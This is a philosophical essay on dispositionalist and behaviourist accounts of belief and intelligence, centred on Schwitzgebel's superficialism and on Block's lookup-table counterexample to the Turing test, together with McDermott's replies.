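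The second objection follows from the first. If behaviour depends on combinations of mental states, then different combinations might produce the same behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have none of the usual dispositions to show it. They are a counterexample to the claim that pain requires those dispositions. Perfect pretenders, who never feel pain but always act as if they did, would be a counterexample to the claim that the dispositions are enough for pain.

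We can construct a similar case for belief. Suppose a woman privately thinks there is no afterlife but decided long ago to act for the rest of her life as if there were one. No bribe or threat would make her give herself away, even to her closest friend. Her outward dispositions match those of a sincere believer, but she doesn't believe in an afterlife.

Block thinks these objections refute behaviourist accounts of belief, desire and pain. But he points out that they don't refute the claim that behaviour can be enough for intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason. An overwhelming desire to seem in pain could make someone without pain behave as if she were in agony. It is much harder to see how a similar desire to seem intelligent could make something without thought respond sensibly in every situation, because anything that could keep up the pretence would apparently have to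 think.

Behavioural dispositions might settle whether someone has any beliefs, even if they don't settle which ones. A woman who pretends to believe in an afterlife, while believing there isn't one, is a counterexample to a behaviourist account of belief in an afterlife. But she still has many beliefs, so her case gives us no reason to doubt that anything with her behavioural dispositions would believe something.

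### Dispositions and capacities

Intelligent beings don't always have the disposition to act intelligently. They may be paralysed, or they may think it wiser to play the fool. Block therefore helps the behaviourist by replacing dispositions with capacities. To a first approximation, he specifies a disposition with a list of conditionals about inputs and outputs:

If input *i*₁ occurs, the system produces output *o*₁.

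If input *i*₂ occurs, the system produces output *o*₂, and so on.

For a capacity, the conditionals also mention internal states:

If the system is in state *s*₁ and input *i*₁ occurs, it produces output *o*₁.

If the system is in state *s*₂ and input *i*₂ occurs, it produces output *o*₂, and so on.

A paralysed woman who hears a question won't answer it, so she lacks the disposition to answer. But she has the capacity, because she would answer if she heard the question and her muscles were working. The internal states this capacity depends on include suitable beliefs and desires as well as working organs in human beings, but in a machine they might only be intact fuses. Block adds that a behaviourist can describe these states in physiological or functional terms, and so avoid using mental terms to define mental terms.

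A behaviourist might prefer to leave out internal states and say that a thing has the capacity to do whatever it could possibly do. Block objects that this would give things too many capacities. Surgeons could have implanted a womb in former US president Jimmy Carter, but that does not give the actual Carter the capacity to bear children. To distinguish the capacities he has from those he might have had, we have to hold some facts about his insides fixed while allowing others to vary.

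So capacities already bring in inner facts, and Block expects some readers to object that this concedes too much for a behaviourist. He allows the concession because he thinks a machine that finds its replies in a stored table would still be a counterexample to behaviourism. But the concession is limited, because the conditionals state when a system would respond, without describing how it gets from the input to the output. Someone who accepts them can say that the paralysed woman would need working muscles, and still deny that it matters how she works out her answers.

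### Putting experience on the surface

Schwitzgebel calls his own view superficialism about belief. A superficialist about some property thinks that having it consists entirely in readily observed "surface" facts, not in deeper facts that take work to discover. For example, a superficialist about human beauty might hold that it depends only on the shape and colour of the body's surface. Superficialists can differ over what counts as the surface. One superficialist about cats might accept a robot that looks and acts like a cat as a cat, while another might count internal organs as part of the surface and require a heart and kidneys, but no particular DNA.

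Schwitzgebel counts three kinds of disposition as surface features of belief. Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. His behavioural dispositions include a tendency to go to the fridge when he wants a beer. His phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise if he opens the fridge and finds no beer. His cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, such as the belief that there is beer in the house.

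Ryle had already included both outward behaviour and inner experience among the dispositions that belief involves. In a passage Schwitzgebel quotes, he writes that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin is prone to skate warily, but also to shudder and "to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Schwitzgebel counts Ryle as a predecessor, though a wavering one, which may be a little optimistic.

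Dispositionalists can use phenomenal dispositions to reply to the case of the lifelong pretender. When the pretender hears a sermon about heaven, she thinks to herself that it isn't true, whereas a sincere believer doesn't. Schwitzgebel gives a similar reply to Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. They still have the experiences that go with such beliefs, and their incapacity excuses their inaction.

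Excuses of this kind are important to the theory because every disposition in the stereotype for a belief holds only if other things are equal. Joe may not offer a thirsty guest a beer if he is stingy, and he won't say he has any if speaking would set off a bomb. Neither counts against his believing there is beer in the fridge. But if he tells the guest he has none, and he isn't lying, confused about the question or under pressure, he probably doesn't realise it is there. Sometimes a belief even disposes people to act in ways that normally suggest the opposite belief. Schwitzgebel notes that a woman who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear a pair to put off a suitor.

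A critic may suspect that a dispositionalist could save any ascription of belief by finding an excuse for behaviour that doesn't fit it. To separate good excuses from bad ones, Schwitzgebel considers excusing a lapse if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances and the general pattern survives. He concludes that this rule only restates what people mean by "other things being equal". He doesn't think anyone can give a more precise rule, but he points out that scientists manage without one too. They can say that a river erodes its outer bank at a bend, even though it won't if the river is frozen, the bank is too hard, or somebody has set up an enormous fan to hold back the water.

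Sometimes a person's dispositions only partly fit the pattern for a belief, and nothing excuses the mismatch. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. It would be misleading to say she is 60 per cent confident that he smokes, because she is quite sure that he does in some situations and quite sure that he doesn't in others. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing it and not believing it. He thinks that once we know all her dispositions, there is nothing more to discover about what she really believes. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states may expect those states to settle whether she believes that he smokes.

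### Defining several states at once

Adding experiences does not by itself answer Chisholm and Geach, because the theory still uses some mental states to explain others. In 2000, Schwitzgebel accepted this. He wanted to say when a particular belief can properly be ascribed to someone, and it is not circular to mention her other beliefs and desires in doing so. Owens (2014) argues instead that when we ascribe mental states to people, we are describing their overall sets of dispositions, so each state does not need a separate stereotype. It would then be unsurprising that no belief has its own fixed effect on behaviour.

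In his later paper on superficialism, Schwitzgebel is more ambitious. He suggests that, ideally, we could eliminate all the terms for cognitive dispositions together by a method called Ramsification, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A toy theory with two mental states shows how this works:

- Someone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry tends to take an umbrella when she goes out.
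- Someone who believes that it is raining tends to feel surprised if she steps out into sunshine.
- Someone who wants to stay dry tends to feel annoyed when a passing car splashes her.

We join the three sentences together and replace "believes that it is raining" with the variable A and "wants to stay dry" with the variable B. Call the result T(A, B). It says that someone in both A and B tends to take an umbrella, that someone in A tends to feel surprised by sunshine, and that someone in B tends to feel annoyed by a splash. We can then define the belief as follows:

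*x* believes that it is raining if and only if there are states A and B such that T(A, B), and *x* is in A.

The desire is defined in the same way, except that *x* is in B. Neither definition uses the words "believes" or "wants", so we can define either state without first defining the other, which answers the charge of circularity. The definitions do mention surprise and annoyance, because Schwitzgebel treats conscious experience as basic. Many functionalists hoped to go further and define every mental state in non-mental terms.

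The toy theory is far too small to be correct. Someone who believes that it is hailing will also take an umbrella and be surprised by sunshine, so the belief that it is hailing could play the part of A just as well. A realistic theory would need clauses about many other states to distinguish this belief from the belief that it is raining. Schwitzgebel also says that nobody could list all the dispositions that belong to a belief, since ordinary people can always think of new ones. If so, nobody could finish writing T, and the elimination is possible only in principle.

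### The alien who hates dungarees

Schwitzgebel's first defence of superficialism is that it agrees with our intuitions about cases. He imagines an alien snooping on our internet and finding an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils in horror and exclaims a word in its own language that it regularly uses for things that disgust it. It reacts to dungarees just as Trina and Jordan do, in its behaviour, experiences and inferences, but its internal architecture is as different from ours as it could be. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would naturally say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

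His second case is the reverse, a being whose architecture is as similar to ours as possible but that has none of the relevant dispositions. It has no inclination to avoid dungarees, to agree that they are hideous or to judge people who wear them. So far as we can imagine such a being, we would deny that it finds them hideous. If our judgements follow dispositions rather than architecture whenever a being has one without the other, that is some reason to think that belief does too.

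In 1976, Michael Dummett made a similar point about understanding language. In a passage that Block quotes, he writes that if a Martian learned to speak a human language, we could attribute to it implicit knowledge of the theory of meaning for that language "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. He says the same about a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to a speaker. Anyone who disagrees seems open to the charge of human chauvinism that Block raises in defence of his own Martians.

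The charge is fair against philosophers who would require believers to share our mechanism. But Block can still hold that some mechanisms rule out intelligence, just as we can travel to Paris by train, by car or on foot, but not by sitting in an armchair.

The same reply applies to the dungarees example. When we picture Schwitzgebel's alien, we probably imagine a rich inner life running on unfamiliar machinery. Our willingness to call the alien a believer shows that we tolerate a great deal of variation in that machinery. But the superficialist needs us to tolerate every variation, even absurdly simple machinery, and our intuitions about the alien may not extend that far.

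### The word we would need anyway

The second defence is pragmatic. Schwitzgebel argues that we care about people's beliefs because we care about what they would do, feel and infer. You want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that you can choose her a birthday present, or guess what she privately thinks of your new boyfriend's clothes. You have no comparable interest in her cognitive architecture, except that it supports these reactions.

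Suppose we decided that only Trina, who has the normal human architecture, believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a different architecture, would merely "schmelieve" it. Schwitzgebel points out that we would then want a third word for what the two have in common, and he suggests "lululieve". We would use this word for new acquaintances, whose architecture we don't know, and for most everyday purposes. It would soon replace the other two. Schwitzgebel concludes that it expresses what we meant by "believe" all along, or what we should have meant.

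The argument makes a good case for having a word like "lululieve", but it is less clear that "believe" already has that meaning. "Sweetener" covers both sugar and saccharin, and someone who only wants her tea to taste sweet needs no narrower term. But sugar is a particular substance, and chemists have good reason to distinguish it from saccharin. Likewise, "believe" might refer to a state with a particular inner nature, even if most people care only about its effects.

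Schwitzgebel can reply that his claim is partly a recommendation. He thinks the ordinary concept of belief has conflicting strands, some suggesting deep inner causes and others only surface patterns. In his view, we can make the concept precise in more than one way and should choose on pragmatic grounds. He said more bluntly in his 2000 paper that asking which account of belief is really true makes no more sense than asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

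This makes the pragmatic defence easier to accept but limits what it can establish. A philosopher who thinks there is already a fact about what belief consists in can accept everything Schwitzgebel says about our interests and still want to know whether dispositions constitute belief.

### A general account of belief

The third defence is a reply to critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who think that a scientific account of belief must look beneath the dispositions. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying cognitive architecture, but he says the result will be a science of how human beings, or perhaps mammals, come to have beliefs. A general account of belief, one that covers aliens and future artificial systems that might be conscious, should not depend too closely on accidental details of human psychology. Even someone who doubts that artificial systems have beliefs should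 not settle the question just by pointing to their different architecture.

He supports this by returning to the example of extraversion. Discovering the neural basis of extraversion in humans would be interesting, but personality psychologists are not unscientific when they define the trait by its typical dispositions. The same could be true of belief.

This defence works best against accounts of belief that rely on many details of human brains. A representationalist can avoid it by requiring only that a believer have some inner representation that plays the right role, since aliens and machines can meet that requirement with very different hardware. She still disagrees with Schwitzgebel about whether inner organisation matters, so he needs his other two arguments to answer her.

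### Who decides where the surface ends?

Superficialism is only as clear as its distinction between surface and deep facts, and Schwitzgebel doesn't think there is one correct way to draw it. An account is deep or superficial only relative to a chosen class of surface facts, and different choices may suit different purposes. For belief, his surface facts exclude brain states and any functional architecture that isn't obvious to ordinary people.

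Schwitzgebel's own choice of what counts as the "surface" of a believer includes some things that other people can't readily observe. For example, nobody can see whether the lifelong pretender is silently disagreeing with the sermon. Outward signs may be poor evidence even of whether something has experiences. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober present an argument against attributing consciousness to robots that engineers designed to mimic its superficial signs. So the surface must be closer to everything people ordinarily have in mind when they call someone a believer than to everything an onlooker would notice.

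Schwitzgebel appeals to what people regard as typical of an attitude, and by default those people are "our well-educated English-speaking peers". For specialised or newly invented terms, he would often rely on a smaller group. In his 2022 blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, he also allows that the stereotype might be scientifically constructed. But then it is hard to see what would stop the judges from including internal mechanism in the stereotype. If every schoolchild learned that beliefs were sentences stored in the brain, well-educated people might come to regard the stored sentence as the most characteristic thing about a belief.

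Schwitzgebel can answer that we should apply labels like "believe" and "desire" to whatever matters most to us in ascribing attitudes, which he thinks is the pattern of what people do, think and feel. He writes that there is "a politics in deciding what in the world deserves such important labels". He imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream of going home loaded with molybdenum and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds. He thinks it would be perverse to wait for a report on their cognitive architecture before saying that they value molybdenum over gold.

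Schwitzgebel also proposes a way to test his view against any rival. Some deep accounts don't allow architecture and dispositions to diverge completely, because they make the right dispositions part of having the relevant inner state. For these accounts, he says, we should take the case where the two diverge as much as the account allows and ask which way of classifying it would serve us better. He bets that classifying by dispositions will usually be better.

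The test may be hard to carry out. Mike Roche, commenting on *Superficialism about Belief*, points out that lacking the surface pattern is itself a reason to deny that someone has the stored representation. There would then be no case on which the two sides disagree. Schwitzgebel replies that it is unclear how far someone can have one without the other, but that Mandelbaum's version of representationalism would count people as believers even when they have little of the surface pattern.

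### What would change Schwitzgebel's mind

Some of Schwitzgebel's arguments depend on how little we know about the mind. In *Superficialism about Belief*, he compares present theories of belief with theories of the planets between Copernicus and Newton. Everyone could predict roughly where Mars would appear in August, but some astronomers thought a crystalline sphere carried it round, while Descartes thought it rode in a vortex. It would have been a mistake to define a planet as a huge ball riding in a vortex, and safer to define it as one of the things in the sky that move in a certain way. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he likewise accuses representationalists of committing to a cartoon sketch of the mind.

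But this is an argument for caution, and it would no longer apply if the science improved. Astronomers did eventually find out what keeps planets in their orbits. In an earlier blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel imagines that researchers have identified the architectural structure people have when they believe their daughter is at school, and writes, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism."

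This is hard to reconcile with his case of the dungarees. If the alien believes that they are hideous even though its architecture is as different as possible from ours, then discovering the human architecture should make no difference to what belief is. We would learn how belief works in humans, just as we would learn how extraversion works in humans by finding its neural basis. The argument from ignorance supports leaving mechanism out of our account for now, but only the arguments from intuition and from our interests support the stronger claim that mechanism is not part of what belief is.

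### Do cognitive dispositions let mechanism back in?

A critic might say that Schwitzgebel already brings inner mechanism into his account by including cognitive dispositions. If part of believing that there is beer in the fridge is being disposed to form other beliefs, then he seems to require a believer to have inner states that lead to one another. The Ramsified definition of believing that it is raining begins with the claim that there are states A and B.

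Whether this makes mechanism matter again depends on what a state is. Suppose A and B must be distinct inner conditions that each help cause the person's behaviour. Then something could have all the right reactions and experiences but not believe that it is raining, because nothing inside it corresponded to A and B separately. The believer's causal organisation would be part of what believing consists in, even if its material and the details of its processing were not. Schwitzgebel's view would then be close to that of functionalists such as David Lewis, whose version of the method he cites.

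But "state" can also mean something less demanding. A vending machine is in one state if the next coin will release a drink, and in another if it needs two more coins. We can say this without knowing how the machine works inside, because we are only describing what it would do. If A and B are states in this sense, then anything with the right overall pattern of reactions has them, however it works inside.

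Schwitzgebel seems to need the less demanding sense. He calls the terms for cognitive states "placeholders" in a network of behavioural and phenomenal dispositions, and he puts low-level functional architecture below the surface. He is also willing to imagine that the BetaHydrians are made entirely of undifferentiated balsa wood and still value molybdenum over gold. He doesn't think this is physically possible, but if it is even conceivable, valuing something can't require separate inner parts with separate causal jobs. Owens defends a similar view of dispositions in general, arguing that we don't ascribe them by picking out particular inner states with particular causal roles.

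Schwitzgebel acknowledges a further dispute between role and realizer functionalists, but he calls it a "metaphysical rabbit-hole" and does not enter it. Role functionalists identify a mental state with the property of having something that plays a certain causal role. Realizer functionalists identify it with whatever plays that role, which in humans is presumably a brain state. Schwitzgebel's comparison with extraversion fits role functionalism better, because on the realizer view human extraversion would be a brain state.

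So Schwitzgebel can include cognitive dispositions without making the internal mechanism part of what belief is. But they then do little to narrow down what can be a believer, because two beings that would act alike and have the same experiences in every possible situation would also share their cognitive dispositions. Only the requirement of conscious experience separates his view from behaviourism, and he says he has no strong objection to a pragmatic defence of a purely behavioural version. Someone who accepts that version has no grounds for denying beliefs to a machine that behaves just as a thinker would but only looks up its answers.

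## The machine that looks up its answers in a table

Block invented such a machine as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence that he developed from the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which after a fixed time. Block argues that we can't define intelligence as passing the test, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program in the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

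Block therefore leaves the judge's verdict out of the definition. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can explain in their own terms what makes a reply sensible, and he lets them speak of capacities instead of dispositions. The result is roughly this:

A system has conversational intelligence if and only if it has the capacity to reply sensibly throughout a conversation, whatever the other party types.

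### How the machine works

There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. Imagine that a very large team with a very large grant goes through them all and keeps those that read as conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines how one particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The team records these conversations on tape, and the machine uses them as follows:

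1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

It carries on like this until the hour is up. The computer scientist McDermott (2013) gives an example in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine answers that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to having lied. The machine then types "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" To produce this apparently witty reply, the machine has only matched three strings of characters and copied out a fourth.

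In a second version, the programmers write just one reply to each remark the judge might begin with, then one reply to each remark the judge might make next, and so on. The result is a tree that divides into a huge number of branches whenever it is the judge's turn, but continues along a single branch when it is the machine's. The machine only has to keep its place in the tree. This version needs less storage than the first because it doesn't record alternative replies, and Block thinks it is no more intelligent.

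He also thinks programmers could in principle build a robot on the same plan. An intelligent being could have eyes like film cameras, which send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures are possible, so only finitely many series can occur in a given time. The programmers could list every series, along with everything the robot's other senses might register, and enter a suitable movement for each. McDermott prefers to discuss the typing machine, because the robot's programmers would have to anticipate everything that could physically happen around it. If a jet flew overhead, the robot might need to comment on the noise.

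### How large the table would be

Suppose the keyboard has 100 characters and each of the judge's remarks is exactly 500 characters long. Each of the 500 places can hold any of the 100 characters, so there are 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible first remarks. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of two remarks and 10³⁰⁰⁰ of three, and the tree must contain a reply to each. Most of these remarks are gibberish, but a sensible person would respond to gibberish too, if only by asking what it meant.

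Block counts meaningful sentences instead. He uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, as he says, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller because it branches only at the judge's remarks. If half the sentences are the judge's, the same assumptions give 10⁷⁵⁰ paths through the tree.

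McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters from a set of 95, which gives about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible remarks. He reduces this to about 10³⁶⁷ by limiting the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for new words and punctuation. He then assumes about fifty exchanges in the hour.

| Estimate | Possibilities at each turn | Turns counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters, remarks of 500 characters | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3 | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |
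| Block, recorded conversations | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Block's assumptions, tree version | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |
| McDermott, tree version | 10³⁶⁷ | 50 | 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ (he gives about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰) |

For comparison, McDermott puts the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. A Planck length is far smaller than any atomic nucleus, yet even the replies to the judge's first remark would not fit in the universe.

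### From sensible replies to psychologism

We can set out Block's argument against the behaviourist definition like this:

1. If the definition is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine is possible, and it would have this capacity.
3. The lookup machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and the definition is incorrect.

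Behaviourists will ask why they should accept that the machine isn't intelligent. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. But he thinks that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems for itself, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the child owes to its parents.

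Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so his argument does not depend on the programmers. Block considers the machine unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort".

Refuting the definition doesn't quite establish psychologism, the doctrine that inner processing helps to determine whether behaviour is intelligent. For that, Block needs an intelligent being and an unintelligent one that would behave identically in all circumstances. He admits he hasn't shown that his machine could match a real person that closely, but he thinks its programmers could use a complete psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to enter exactly what she would say. If she is intelligent and the machine isn't, the difference can't be in how they would behave.

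The difference between Aunt Bertha and the machine may not be in their processing, since she also has conscious experiences and the machine presumably has none. Schwitzgebel could therefore deny that the machine believes anything without saying that its mechanism matters in itself. The example is a direct problem only for the view that behavioural dispositions or capacities are enough for belief.

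Block's conclusion is about intelligence rather than belief, because he thinks the standard objections have already refuted behaviourist accounts of belief. But those objections left open whether behaviour could settle that a system has some beliefs or other. If we add the premise that anything with beliefs has thought or reason, the lookup machine could show that behaviour doesn't settle even this.

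Someone might reject that premise. Block finds it plausible that being intelligent consists in having beliefs, desires and other mental states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to the senses. On this view, a system whose beliefs never affected one another might have beliefs without being intelligent. Dennett, who ascribes a few beliefs even to thermostats, might say something similar about the machine. Block says in passing that the machine has no mental states, but to establish this he would have to show that processing too simple for thought is also too simple for belief.

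Block denies that this is chauvinist, since his Martians do reason, though differently from us. He faults the machine for lacking a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more about what richness is, but he doesn't think his argument depends on it. We could likewise reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one.

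### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Many people first object that the machine is physically impossible. Block replies that his argument only requires it to be logically possible, because behaviourists are trying to define what intelligence is, and such a definition must hold in every possible case.

A behaviourist might say instead that the definition states a law of human psychology. But the machine can't be built because the laws of physics limit how much information fits into a given space and how fast it can travel. Block argues that these laws could have been different while human psychology stayed the same. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tape might fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons might agree to record it. People in that world would have the same psychology as we do, but the behaviourist's law would be false.

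Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, defends an ascriptivist view on which a being has a thought if and only if we could interpret it as having that thought. She rejects Block's conclusion but agrees that ascriptivists shouldn't object that the lookup-table machine is physically impossible. They say that our concept of thought doesn't depend on how a thinker works inside, so it would be odd for them to make it depend on the physical limits of data storage.

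The size of the table does affect what we can infer from a machine's conversation. If no such table could exist in our universe, no real machine can be conversing with us by looking up whole conversations. McDermott cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his test would be thinking. A counterexample that exists only in some other possible world doesn't refute that claim.

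Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests of a fixed length. Block replies that people die, so no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His opponent might answer that a person could go on forever if we set aside death, boredom and limits of memory, whereas the table would still run out. Block accepts this. But to say what a person could do under those conditions, his opponent must separate the mechanisms that handle language from those responsible for memory and motivation, which means describing how a person works inside.

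Dennett objected to an early version of the argument at a conference in 1978. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. Drawing on this, Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system produce its sensible replies without such an explosion. According to Block, Dennett said that he accepted the amended definition. Block replies that this is already a form of psychologism, because it places a condition on inner processing. That seems right, and the concession is surprising because Dennett otherwise leaves mechanism out of his test for being a believer.

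The condition may also be the wrong one. Block suspects that human minds only postpone the explosion long enough to get by, in which case a strict version of the requirement would exclude us. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, doubts that efficiency matters. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but they still regulate it. Similarly, a lookup machine might think, but very inefficiently.

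### Cyrano and Christian

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its processing. If so, behaviourists can also deny that the machine is intelligent.

Cameron sets out Ben-Yami's argument, which compares the machine to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Christian stands under Roxane's balcony and repeats the poetic lines that Cyrano whispers to him. Roxane takes him for a poet, but she wouldn't if she knew how he spoke without help. Ben-Yami thinks the judge makes a similar mistake about the machine. It gives sensible answers only because its programmers happened to enter sensible ones, and if they had entered nonsense, it would have typed nonsense. To find out what it can really do, we need to know what happened to it before the conversation, which an ordinary observer could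 learn without studying how it processes its inputs.

Block partly answers this by comparing the machine to a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions and thinks of the answers. Christian is like the radio, since Cyrano can hear Roxane. But the machine's programmers never hear the judge, so the machine must have some capacity that the radio lacks.

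Cameron adds that every thinker depends on something that could have gone wrong. If a person's brain had developed differently, she might have talked nonsense too, but we don't conclude that her actual capacity to think is limited to exceptional circumstances. The machine's capacity to reply sensibly is stable and general once the programmers have finished. It also doesn't seem to matter that others thought of all its replies in advance. Some religious believers hold that God has predestined every human thought, and they don't infer that people never think.

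These replies seem to weaken Ben-Yami's comparison, but the machine that came about by accident causes a deeper problem for him. Nobody entered its answers, so it isn't repeating anyone's lines. He could say that it lacks the right kind of past, but he would then have to explain why a thing's past should affect whether it can think now.

### McDermott's three ground rules

McDermott thinks philosophers have accepted Block's conclusion without considering closely enough what the table would have to be like. He proposes three rules for discussing it:

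1. The table must be exhaustive, with a reply to every sequence of remarks that the judge could type.
2. It must not be the work of thinking beings who acted out all the possible conversations.
3. We must leave open the possibility that a computer program could model everything about a human mind except, perhaps, conscious experience.

The table has to be exhaustive, which distinguishes it from an ordinary program that uses a few tricks. Suppose the judge types, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine for the name. A programmer might store the name and insert it into the reply. This would merge countless branches of the tree that differ only in whether the judge is called Pradeep, Fred or Michio. But even a dozen such tricks would hardly reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. McDermott argues that to make the program small enough to exist, its designers would have to solve hard problems about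 how people use knowledge and follow a topic. If they did, we could no longer assume that the program was mindless.

Block suggests some short cuts. The judge could keep to the 850 words of Basic English, and the machine could ramble like a bored person or borrow tricks from Weizenbaum's program. McDermott replies that nobody has shown that a small table with added tricks could pass a serious test. Block can accept this objection because his main argument doesn't need the short cuts.

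The ban on acting out the conversations is more controversial, because that is how Block tells us to imagine the table being written. McDermott begins with a single actor at the other end of the line who pretends to be Aunt Bertha. The judge is obviously talking to the actor. Next, about 10³⁶⁷ actors each prepare an answer to one possible opening remark before the judge types anything. The judge then types a remark and receives the answer prepared for it, and the actors start on the next turn. McDermott thinks the judge is still talking to actors, but with a delay. The delay grows if they prepare two or three turns ahead, and when they prepare for the whole hour, they have written Block's table. Since McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops communicating with the actors, he concludes that the finished table merely transmits what was in their minds.

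Block's remarks about the radio suggest a way to tell whether the judge is conversing with the actors. As long as the actors are only a few turns ahead, what the judge types still affects what they think about next. Once they have written the whole table, nothing the judge types can affect them, and they could all be dead, so it is hard to see how the judge could be conversing with them. In any case, a table that arose by accident would satisfy the rule, and Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than the others.

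McDermott defends the last rule by pointing out that much of cognitive science assumes such models are possible. If that assumption is false, he would grant that a program that passed the test would be unintelligent, much as he would grant that a perpetual-motion machine would use a lot of fuel. But this would then be true of any program that passed, not just one that used a table.

### Turning a mind into a table

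McDermott first argues that the tree doesn't show whether a machine is trivial. Any computer that runs for an hour goes through a finite number of states, and a tree can describe what it would type in response to each sequence of remarks. Such a tree can describe a program that reasons as well as one that looks things up, because it includes only the replies and not how the machine produces them.

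Block can answer that his machine gets there by searching a table, since he designed it that way. McDermott's main argument is therefore about the table. He supposes that a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, and that it has beliefs if she does. The program reads the judge's remark, works out a reply from its stored information about her life and the conversation so far, types the reply, updates the information and begins again. A series of mechanical changes would turn this program into a table:

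1. Add a record of how much of the hour remains, so that the program can repeat its cycle only a limited number of times.
2. At the point where the program reads a remark, add a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ remarks it might read.
3. In each branch, the remark and the stored information are now both known. Calculate the reply in advance, and replace the instructions for working it out with an instruction to type it. If the program uses random numbers, choose them now.
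4. Each branch leads to another cycle. Make the same changes there, and continue until every branch has run out of time.
5. Rearrange the branches into a single list of instructions, each of which gives the reply to type if the judge has typed certain remarks in a certain order.

The original program might store the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb and consult it whenever the judge asks about him. In the finished table, the name "Herb" appears in a vast number of separate replies. The fact itself is no longer stored, but the replies already reflect every difference it could have made to the conversation.

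Software engineers make milder changes of this kind to speed programs up, for example by replacing a step that repeats three times with three copies of that step. McDermott asks at what point the program would stop being intelligent. What it types would never change, and no single alteration seems enough to destroy a mind. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, the table does too, and that nobody can therefore simply dismiss the table as mindless.

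But a long series of small changes can remove something important. Consider a program that finds the squares of the numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplication. We could replace its calculations with stored answers, one number at a time. Its answers would stay the same, but by the end it wouldn't multiply anything. Block's supporters can say that McDermott's changes remove thinking in the same way.

McDermott anticipates the objection that his changes replace thinking with mere dispositions to type things. He replies that the usual case against behaviourism fails here. Philosophers have found it impossible to define a belief by listing what someone who has it would do, but only finitely many things can happen to this program in its hour of life, so the list would be enormous but finite. Even if he is right, the list would specify only what the original program would type when it had a given belief.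 It wouldn't show that anything that typed the same replies had the belief too.

Calculating the replies in advance also raises a difficulty, because someone or something has to carry out the steps that the original program would have taken in response to every possible remark. If running the program is enough for thought, as McDermott's argument supposes, then a huge amount of thinking seems to go on while the table is being built. The finished table would be a record of that thinking, just as a table written by actors is a record of theirs. McDermott describes the changes as "perfectly mindless", but if they aren't, his ban on acting out the conversations would exclude his own table.

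### Accepting the machine as a thinker

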